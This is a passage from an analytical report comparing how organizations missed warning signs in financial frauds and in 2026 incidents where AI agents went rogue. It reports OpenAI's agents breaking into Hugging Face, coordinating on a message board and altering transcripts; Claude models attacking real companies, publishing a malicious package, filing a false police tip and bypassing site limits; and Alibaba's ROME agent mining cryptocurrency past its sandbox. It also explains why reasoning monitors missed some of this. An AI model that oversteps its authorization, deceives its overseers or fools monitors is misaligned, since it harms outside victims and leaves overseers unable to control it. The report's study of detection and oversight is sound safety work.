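OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The requirement covers tests like those in July, which ran unmonitored. Weaker models can still fall outside the rule, and OpenAI has not disclosed the capability of the models that started the board in May.

OpenAI also aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

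This default pause is probably the most important change. Under the new rule, a test stops unless somebody shows that continuing is safe, whereas on June 27 it continued unless somebody made a case for stopping it. The responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so under the new rule they would probably have had to pause the test. They could have avoided pausing only by treating the hacking as a normal part of a hacking test, and OpenAI's definition of a false alarm will have to rule that out.

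The July 19 timeline gives a rough idea of how much the rule could help. If the 12:03 alert had taken 30 minutes to reach the responders, and they had used their full 30 minutes to investigate, they would have paused the tests by 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. Events also moved more slowly at Hugging Face than at Knight Capital. The agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first command on one server to control across several groups of servers, so an hour's delay would have left time to intervene.

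OpenAI also promised to name who may pause a test, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Naming someone to approve restarts would have mattered on July 7 only if that person had heard about the message board. The plan therefore sets out which behavior staff must report to their superiors, including unauthorized coordination between agents. Much of this was still under development when OpenAI published the plan.

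### The critics and the limits of the outside investigation

Much of the criticism concerns the earlier warnings, the focus of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats the case as a failure of monitoring and governance. OpenAI can fairly reply that the agents used flaws nobody had known about, which helps explain how they got out but not why the work continued after staff had seen them outside.

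In its technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which leaves open whether anyone made a mistake. In a shorter post published the same day, it admits one, writing that the signals "should have" triggered an earlier response.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. The investigators partly described them, reporting that OpenAI told the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned them that other methods would fail. This makes it hard to blame the attack on a vague request.

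Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. During the first two visits they worked with at most 285 transcripts, which contained about 30 percent of the relevant activity. They discovered the successful tampering only on the third visit, after OpenAI had supplied a much fuller set. To test how complete that set was, they picked 100 messages from the board at random, searched for the agents that had written them, and found a likely match for 99. This is good evidence that few of the agents involved were missing, although OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

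The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One described an agent's deceptive change to Hugging Face's code but did not make clear that the change was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is less reliable than broad findings such as the size of the board, because it depends on the analysis agents recognizing deception.

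OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it could remove confidential information from the published version. The investigators acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that this affected some of their judgment calls, though they stood by their conclusions.

The agreed scope was a more serious limit. It covered June 26 to July 13 and left out the earlier training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. The seven questions the investigators agreed to answer were about the agents and the test. None covered why staff let the test continue on June 27 or what the leaders knew when the tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI says it is still reviewing those processes itself.

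Regulators may have trouble filling the gap. The Next Web points out that the European Union requires companies to report serious incidents involving models they have put on the market, but the main model in this attack was never put on the market. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Those records would help explain the agents' behavior, but staff messages and incident notes are more likely to show the decisions of June 27 and July 7. Fifteen American states have told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general has sent it a subpoena.

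## Anthropic and Alibaba: agent actions found by old records and by a firewall

When OpenAI announced on July 21, 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic had records of its own agents' actions that nobody had fully searched. It began searching them on July 23 and by the next day knew that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations, the first in April. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had learned of a misbehaving agent from its cloud network's firewall. Neither company got its first warning from a system for monitoring agents.

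### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Six of them contained break-ins. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests.

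In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the text on its assigned target and attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. In one of these it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. It also found accounts with names like "ctf" (short for capture the flag), which Anthropic suspects other AI agents left there.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the last run, an unreleased research model lost its target because the test shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model broke into unrelated systems nearby and stopped when it recognized a real company's name.

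Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the search and notified Irregular and the three organizations on July 27. At first it could reach only two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. Hugging Face had caught OpenAI's agents by itself, but Anthropic could not have relied on these organizations to do the same.

### The belief that the tests were offline

Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular believed this, but a wrong setting had left the test machines connected. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies but does not explain what each had expected the other to do.

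The false belief that the tests were offline also made the break-ins harder to recognize. The exercises asked Claude to attack a company, and good exercises contain realistic details, so a transcript of a real attack looked much like one of a successful test. A reader who held that belief had little reason to check whether the company existed.

The companies could have tested the belief by trying to reach an ordinary website from every machine involved before each exercise. Checking only the model's own machine would have revealed Opus 4.7's direct internet connection but missed the research model's route, which went through the machines it was attacking.

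Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) admits that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests while they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards, using automated tools.

Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 5 percent of the 141,006 runs, the chance of including at least one of the six bad runs would have been 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. For a 95 percent chance, it would have had to review about 39 percent of the runs, and the reviewing tool would still have had to identify the attack as real. Anthropic has not published the size of its samples.

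Live monitoring would have left plenty of time to intervene before the harm occurred. Mythos 5 reached the internet after about 30 actions and settled on its plan by about the 70th, but it did not publish the package until about the 1,400th of its 1,881 actions. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours. If the actions were evenly spaced, at least seven hours passed between the plan and the package's publication.

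Anthropic's lapse was an attention failure of the kind Ocasio describes, because the company was working on security in other areas. In April, the month of the earliest break-in it reported in July, it began a company-wide security drive, and it later moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also watched its training runs. In February it had noticed a model writing notes to a nonexistent reviewer, a habit it had learned from flawed training tasks, and undid three days of training. "What this work missed was evaluations", Anthropic wrote, especially those that outside firms had built.

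Even the closely watched training had a weakness also seen at Société Générale. Automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

### The transcripts the first search missed

Anthropic had used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The nonprofit METR, which had also investigated OpenAI's agents, was going to review the incidents. In August, before that review began, Anthropic discovered while gathering records for it that the search had missed a batch of tests with internet access. One of those tests included a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

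Anthropic described this case in an assessment published on September 9. The model had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It detected this and tried to end the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had set up its testing software incorrectly. The model tried to end the task seven more times. It also searched for other targets, broke into a stranger's machine and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model reached its text limit.

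The failed commands were the clearest warning in any of Anthropic's incidents. A monitor would only have needed to count failed attempts to stop, without judging the model's intentions or knowing whether the target was real. Anthropic could have investigated the run in January and found both the broken command and the open connection, three months before the next break-in it has dated.

After this discovery, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, 3,400 times as many as before. They included training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to review them.

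The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding known cases is a sensible test of a search, but with only four cases, a search that catches just 80 percent of such incidents would still find them all 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, so they were easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of harm.

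### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a less serious group of incidents. In one test, an older and smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It submitted the page's tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description of a suspect.

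Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the company acknowledged that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28.

The police did not know about the false tip either until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam label kept the tip from wasting detectives' time, but it also meant nobody had a reason to ask who had sent it. Similarly, the software library's security system removed Mythos 5's malicious package within about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the package only by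 searching its own transcripts.

The table gives the detection lag for each incident that Anthropic has at least roughly dated. Where only the month is known, the table gives a range from the shortest possible lag to the longest. The June date is less certain than the others because it comes from a mention of the month in the research model's reasoning.

| Incident | Happened | Anthropic found it | Detection lag |
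|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | January | August | 182 to 242 days |
| Earliest break-in reported in July | April | July 24 | 85 to 114 days |
| Break-ins by the research model | June | July 24 | 24 to 53 days |
| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days |

OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the theft of data from Hugging Face, but in that case the victim had raised the alarm. Anthropic's delays were almost entirely time when nobody was looking, and once it searched, it found three incidents in about a day. Like Anthropic, UBS had examined itself after a scandal at a competitor, but it reviewed its controls and concluded that they were adequate. Anthropic searched its records for actual cases, which is less likely to give false reassurance.

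The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Most of the delay was in detection. Anthropic found the tip 72 days after the model sent it and, by the police's account, notified them nine days later, on October 7. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic gives the date as October 8, when it says it had finished its technical review. In July, Anthropic had notified the organizations it could reach about the break-ins within three days of finding them.

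The October disclosure also covered cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on other websites, including some run by government agencies. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior. This remedy is crude, but it works even if the monitoring misses the behavior. However, it doesn't cover internal use outside tests, where some of the incidents happened, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In one, Bot Mutiny reports, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee while helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project.

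### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure means the model itself behaves in ways its developers do not want. Anthropic argued that the models had been told they were offline and had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real companies were part of the exercise. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

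By August 31, Anthropic was describing the incidents as a failure of both security and the models' conduct. The September assessment focused on the conduct and found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic conceded that its July account of the models' beliefs had been too confident, because it was "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

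The best evidence for the change comes from experiments on Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results it had seen during its run, one result at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so for only about 1 percent. It could therefore recognize the real internet, but it read the same evidence differently once it had a plan to carry out.

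Anthropic also restarted the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 percent of replays, about as often as before. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have changed the behavior. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet reliably stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route.

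The July explanation did not fit Opus 4.7 well either. The model recognized that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission to attack. Every time researchers asked who had given that permission, it conceded that its actions were not authorized.

The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it seemed. When Anthropic replayed the run many times from that moment, for up to ten actions, the model backed off in only 5.5 percent of the replays. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time. But if a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

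A case outside Anthropic supports the same conclusion. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions in one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an unknown open connection cannot explain those actions.

Still, the first explanation was right about how to prevent the break-ins. Anthropic believes none of the four would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. A working way to quit an impossible task might also have helped. When researchers replayed the research model's run and offered it a command for quitting, it always used the command within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit.

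Anthropic's mistake in July was to rely on the models' own explanations for their actions, much as Société Générale's staff had relied on Kerviel's. Automated monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested several of its newer monitors on the old transcripts. Those that block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably, but those that review an agent's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the agent's claim that everything was simulated as true. As with OpenAI's tests of its own monitors, these results come from cases the company had already studied.

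The later explanation is more believable partly because it is less flattering to Anthropic, which sells these models. But much of it depends on grades that AI models gave to other models' answers, and staff could not check all of them by hand. Attempts to read the models' internal states gave only weak evidence. Anthropic has not found a single cause in the models' training. It has agreed to let METR investigate all four break-ins for at least eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

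### Alibaba's firewall

Irregular's tests also produced network logs, and Anthropic acknowledges that reviewing them more thoroughly could have helped. At Alibaba, a network record triggered an alert without anyone deciding to search it. *Let It Flow*, a technical paper published in December 2025, describes how an Alibaba team built ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs code. During training, ROME attempted tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to contain any damage. The software running the sandboxes was supposed to restrict each one's network access.

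Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, and the team held an urgent meeting. Some of the traffic was probing Alibaba's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing many calculations.

The team first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong network setting or an outside attacker. That was a sensible guess, since criminals often hijack servers for mining, but it directed attention away from the agent. The violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs.

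The team then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. If such episodes took up 5 percent of the day, the chance that ten unrelated alerts would all fall within them would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in 10 trillion. The match would mean much less if the agent had been running code all day, because then any alert would have coincided with it. The model's logs provided more direct evidence, showing the agent starting the actions that led to the traffic.

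The agent had used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. In another case, it had opened a remote-access connection to a computer outside Alibaba. According to *Let It Flow*, neither action was part of the agent's instructions or necessary for its tasks.

The team's charts of training progress had not provided the first warning. They mostly track how well the agent does its tasks, and an agent can do well while also mining. If mining took 2 percent of the processors' capacity, training might run about 2 percent slower, which the team could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

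Because the firewall was separate from the training system, it recorded the traffic regardless of what the agent wrote about its own actions. The team could therefore compare two independent records, as in a bank reconciliation. The false belief that misled Anthropic's monitor would not have affected the firewall. But a firewall can flag only traffic that looks wrong. Haiku 4.5's police tip came from a test that involved visiting public websites, and its traffic would have looked like that of any other visitor filling in a form.

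### What the ROME paper leaves out

The paper describes the incident in a few paragraphs of a section about training data. It gives no date for the first alert or the start of the mining, so the detection lag is unknown. The firewall may have caught the mining within minutes, or the agent may have been mining for weeks without triggering an alert. The team later analyzed its logs for unsafe behavior, but the paper doesn't report how many episodes there were or whether any came before that morning.

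It also omits how much computing power the agent diverted, what this cost, whether the mining earned anything and who controlled the account that would have received the money. Knowing who controlled that account, or which computer was at the other end of the remote connection, could help rule out a human attacker.

Something in the training material may also have prompted the behavior. The team built many of its tasks from public code, which could have contained a mining program or instructions to run one. The paper rules out requests to mine in the task instructions, but it does not discuss the files that came with the tasks. Without the logs, outsiders cannot tell whether the agent came up with the idea of mining itself or followed something it had found.

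The account also does not explain how the traffic got past the sandbox's restrictions, whether anyone paused training after the first alert, or how long the team spent looking for an outside attacker. It describes new training examples meant to teach the agent safer behavior, but does not give the rate of violations before and after the team introduced them.

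## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table covers twelve of the cases, ordered from most to least concealment. The duration is the detection lag where the dates are known.

| Case | Concealment | Duration | First recorded signal | Who held it | What exposed the process | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barings | Heavy | 32 months | Daily margin data that included the secret account | The group's securities arm | London staff checking the Singapore accounts | £927m, including closing costs |
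| Société Générale | Heavy | 30 months | An unauthorized €10m position, July 2005 | Kerviel's first manager | A capital calculation, then a phone call to another bank | €4.9bn |
| JPMorgan | Some: flattering prices | About 4 months | Breaches of risk limits, January 2012 | Risk staff and top executives | Press reports and collateral disputes | At least $6.2bn |
| Wells Fargo | Some: faked deposits and phone numbers | At least 14 years | Cheating by almost a whole branch, 2002 | The bank's managers | Newspaper articles and regulators | About 3.5m suspect accounts |
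| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Some: altered transcripts | 55 days | Forbidden internet access, about May 26 | An internal team | OpenAI's own security alert, then a comparison with Hugging Face's findings | Private data copied from another company |
| Vancouver index | None | 22 months | An index that fell while share prices rose | The exchange and investors | Consultants who corrected the calculation | An index 574 points too low |
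| Patriot battery | None | About 100 hours of running | Israeli data, two weeks before the attack | The project office in Alabama | The missile strike | 28 deaths |
| Knight Capital | None | 45 minutes | 97 automatic emails | A group of employees | Positions visible on screen | More than $460m |
| Claude, 2025 | None | About 5 weeks | Users' complaints, early August | Anthropic | More, and more detailed, complaints | Worse answers for some users |
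| ChatGPT, 2025 | None | 3 days | Testers' unease before the launch | OpenAI's managers | User feedback and internal data | Flattering and sometimes harmful answers |
| Anthropic's agents, 2026 | None | Up to 242 days | Repeated failed attempts to quit a task | Nobody had read the transcript | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Four break-ins |
| Alibaba's agent | None reported | Not published | A firewall alert | The cloud network's firewall | Matching alert times with training records | Not published |

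Seven of the twelve cases involved no known concealment, but some of them lasted almost as long as the frauds. The Vancouver index was wrong for 22 months, while Kerviel's secret trading lasted 30 months. The longest case, at Wells Fargo, depended only on small deceptions.

Concealment mattered more once somebody asked a question. At Barings and Société Générale, the trader causing the oddities was also the one who could explain them, so staff who asked got a false answer and stopped worrying. Checking such an answer requires a record that the trader can't alter. The Patriot crews, by contrast, would have told the project office how long their batteries had been running if anyone had asked.

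Nobody had examined the first signal in only four of the twelve cases: Barings' margin data, the falling Vancouver index, Knight's emails and the transcript of Anthropic's agent. In the other eight, somebody saw the signal and usually understood part of it. Kerviel's manager caught an unauthorized position, and OpenAI's team saw agents on the internet. They either thought the problem was small or did not make its importance clear to others. Alibaba's team responded better, calling an urgent meeting after the first alert, though it initially suspected the wrong cause.

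In eight of the twelve cases, outsiders helped expose the process by supplying information or prompting the search for it. They included customers, journalists, a rival company and the bank that Kerviel had falsely named as the other party to a trade. These outsiders were no better informed overall than the organization, but they had different records or no reason to accept the usual explanation.

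These counts come from well-known failures, so they are weak evidence of how often each kind of failure occurs. Experiments and surveys from other fields are a better test of the explanations.

### Why people miss rare things

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often the images contained one. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and later studies have found it in searches for road hazards, weapons in luggage and skin lesions.

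People miss even rarer targets more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

Professionals make the same kind of error. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old breast scans to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, but so few were added at a time that only about 1 percent of all the scans the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the 50 added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a single session and missed 12 percent on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed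 in the clinic.

The two settings also differed because the radiologists knew that the later session was a study and that no patient's treatment depended on it. If anything, that should have made them less careful, so it is unlikely to explain why they found more.

When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and become more reluctant to call a doubtful object a target. The second effect closely resembles what happened at Société Générale, where staff repeatedly found the odd trades but classified them as recording errors. They had learned from experience that most odd trades were errors.

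*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* supports the idea that this learning matters. In the study, medical professionals and novices sorted blood cells without knowing in advance how rare the abnormal ones were. Both groups missed more abnormal cells when those cells were rare, though the effect was smaller for the professionals. The effect almost disappeared when participants got no feedback on their answers, presumably because they had no way to learn how often to expect abnormal cells.

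However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, greatly reduced the misses by letting people correct their last answer, which suggests that some misses are hasty responses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, repeatedly asked 60 people whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses. These explanations can all be partly true, but they suggest different remedies. Letting people reopen a case helps those who answered too fast much more than those who were daydreaming.

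Another limit of the experiments is that participants had to look at every image, whereas nobody at Barings opened the file with the margin data and Knight's staff generally did not read the emails. Rarity can affect what people see only if they look, so the experiments support the attention explanation only for alerts that people open and dismiss. Ocasio's point about meetings and routines still better explains why records go unread.

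Making people search harder has mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several unsuccessful attempts, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which areas they had not examined. Adding a second reader helped in one study but not in another.

Planting extra targets works better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared in 10 percent of the displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, most of them containing a T, the students found more of the real targets, with no increase in false alarms. In another experiment with two targets, T and O, detection improved more for the letter the researchers had planted more often.

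Many countries require airports to use software that projects fake weapons onto the X-ray images of real bags. A bank could similarly put invented discrepancies into its reconciliations and count how many its staff investigate. This would measure how alert the staff are and probably improve their search for that kind of discrepancy, but it would do less to prepare them for a trader who uses a new method of deception.

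Money also affects what people find. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned larger rewards than others. But rarity still influenced people's searches more than the rewards did.

### Who pays the auditor

People rarely write down that they avoided a question to protect their income, so case files are a poor place to look for incentive failures. Only Wells Fargo's records contain fairly direct evidence of one. A better way to find them is to have two parties measure the same thing, only one of which has a reason to skew the result.

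Four economists did this in Gujarat, an Indian state with serious industrial pollution. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules set penalties for dishonest auditors and limited how many years in a row one firm could audit the same factory, but in practice auditors faced little oversight. They often charged less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that they skipped some.

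Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers and the state regulator made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
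- An independent agency repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, auditors reported only 7 percent of factories over the limit when the true figure was 59 percent, according to Duflo and colleagues' research summary. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

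Some auditors worked for factories in both groups, and they reported more truthfully under the new system. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The factories also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest cut it most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Because the researchers introduced all four changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Other evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The new fee was also higher than the usual price, so some auditors may have become more careful to avoid losing better-paid work.

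Under the old system in Gujarat, as at JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, the people being checked had power over the people checking them. At JPMorgan, the man who built the new risk model reported to a trader who wanted a lower number. At Wells Fargo, the retail division's risk officer reported to the head of that division. The Gujarat experiment makes it more believable that such arrangements distort reports even when no email proves it, though a factory's power to replace its auditor is a more direct threat than a manager's influence over a colleague.

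Better incentives for auditors would not have fixed the problem at Barings. Its internal auditors did not work for Leeson, and in August 1994 they frankly criticized his running both trading and settlement. Their report had little effect because nobody made sure he gave up any of his duties. The Gujarat reform of pollution auditors' incentives worked partly because the regulator was prepared to punish factories once it had credible figures.

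### Tips and the theft in Dixon

In ACFE's 2026 fraud survey, which has the best figures on reporting, tips exposed 43 percent of the cases. Organizations with a formal reporting channel, such as a hotline or web form, detected frauds after a median of 11 months and lost $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 for those without one.

Hotlines may not account for all of this difference, because an organization that sets one up probably has other good controls. Tips are also fairly slow. Frauds exposed by a tip had lasted a median of 12 months, compared with 8 for those found by reconciling accounts and 6 for those found by surveillance or monitoring. A tip requires somebody to notice the fraud, become sure enough to speak and find a person who will listen. Tips are useful mainly because they can reveal things that no control was designed to find.

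Theft can go unnoticed for years, as it did in Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 16,000 people. According to *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office), Crundwell, who ran the city's finances, stole $53.7 million, or about $3,400 for each resident. In December 1990 she opened a secret bank account in the city's name. She moved $181,000 into it in 1991 and $5.8 million in 2008, and spent the money on horses, houses and other personal expenses. She forged 159 invoices from the State of Illinois to deceive the city's auditors. In budget meetings she blamed the city's lack of money on the economy and late payments from the state.

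The account's statements came by post, so Crundwell collected the city's mail herself. When she was away, a relative or a colleague picked it up and set her mail aside. In 2011 she took twelve weeks of unpaid leave on top of four weeks of paid vacation, and the city clerk, Kathe Swanson, covered for her. Swanson asked for all the city's bank statements. Shaw Local's *Dixon mayor, clerk endured 6 months of silence* (2012) reports that one was for an account she had never seen, although she had prepared the monthly financial report several times before.

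Kerviel had avoided taking leave, but the Dixon case shows that an absence alone may not expose a fraud. Crundwell had been away before, and her arrangements for the mail had protected her. Swanson discovered the account because she got the records from the bank. The city could have found it in any year by asking its banks to list every account in its name.

Once Swanson had noticed the account, the reporting worked well. She took the statement to the mayor, Jim Burke, who asked whether the account might have an innocent purpose. She had already checked and couldn't connect it to anything the city was doing. Burke went to the FBI on November 18, 2011, almost 21 years after the account opened. He had the authority to act and didn't need to rely on Crundwell for an explanation.

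The theft continued for another five months because Burke and Swanson kept quiet to protect the investigation. Prosecutors said Crundwell moved more than $3 million into the account during that time. The FBI arrested her in April 2012, and a judge later sentenced her to 19 years and 7 months in prison.

### How hindsight changes a signal

Readers of these cases already know how they ended, which makes the signals look clearer than they were. Doctors have the same problem with breast scans. When a scan reveals a cancer, they can often see signs of it on the patient's previous scan, which a colleague had passed as normal. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of how many cancers radiologists miss range from 10 to 35 percent, depending partly on whether the reviewer knows about the later diagnosis.

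An inspector who reads a rogue trader's emails after the loss has the same advantage. The inspector knows that the trader committed fraud and only has to find the traces, while a clerk who received one of those emails at the time had to decide whether there was any fraud.

At Société Générale, inspectors found 315 people besides Kerviel who needed a closer look, none of whom had used his methods. That makes one culprit in 316, or about 0.3 percent, roughly the share of women in routine breast screening who have cancer. By this rough measure, a clerk who assumed that any one of these people was honest would almost certainly have been right.

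A radiologist who called every scan clear would also nearly always be right, but hospitals pay people to read them all because missing a cancer is much worse than checking a healthy patient. The same reasoning applies to the bank. If a thorough review of one person had cost €50,000, reviewing all 316 would have cost about €16 million, or 0.3 percent of the €4.9 billion loss. The bank did not know in advance that one of them would cost it billions, but even a one in ten chance of finding a fraud that size would have justified the reviews.

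Hindsight distorts some signals more than others. Before the official inquiry into Barings appeared, The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers* reported that "hindsight now shows" managers might have limited the disaster by heeding the warnings, although the sums involved in those warnings were "mere fractions" of the real losses. That is a good reason to be lenient toward people who thought the round sums in Leeson's cash requests were just untidy bookkeeping.

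The defence that warning signs are clear only in hindsight is much weaker for those who received the auditors' report in August 1994. The auditors did not know what Leeson was hiding, yet they wrote that he had too much power and should give up some of his duties. Similarly, in 2004 a Wells Fargo investigator recommended reducing or abolishing the sales goals, twelve years before the scandal of 2016. Hindsight cannot have influenced either document. The defence is strongest for the first note that an agent left on OpenAI's server, which was a request for a missing file.

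To judge these cases fairly, we should ask whether people had a reason to check at the time and an easy way to do it. The Patriot project office had both, since checking took only one line of arithmetic on the Israeli data. Anthropic had a reason to check when users complained in early August 2025, but no quick test would have found such a rare fault. The early complaints look important now mainly because we know the fault was real.

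### The organizations missing from the list

Charles Perrow's objection to Turner's theory is harder to answer. He argued that inquiries examine only systems that failed. A manager who receives a warning needs to know how often such warnings lead to failure. To find out, researchers would also have to count the organizations that ignored similar warnings and came to no harm.

In 84 percent of the cases in the ACFE survey, the fraudster had shown at least one behavioral red flag. Crundwell, for example, had a horse farm, several homes and a luxury motor home on a salary of $80,000. A successful horse breeder might have owned the same things, though they look damning now that the fraud is known.

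Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 employees are stealing, and 84 percent of them, or about 8, show a red flag. If 20 percent of the 990 honest employees show one too, that adds 198 people, so only about 4 percent of the employees with a red flag are stealing. If 1 percent of the honest employees show one, the share rises to 46 percent. A manager therefore can't judge from the 84 percent alone how much a red flag means. The manager also needs the rate among honest employees, which ACFE doesn't have because it studied only fraud cases.

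Famous cases are also unusual in how they end. Tips expose more ordinary frauds than anything else, but no tip from an employee to a superior stopped any of the twelve processes in the table. The cases are in the table partly because the usual ways of catching a problem had already failed, so they don't show that tips are ineffective against large failures. When a tip stops a trader at a loss of £50,000, there is usually no public inquiry or book about it.

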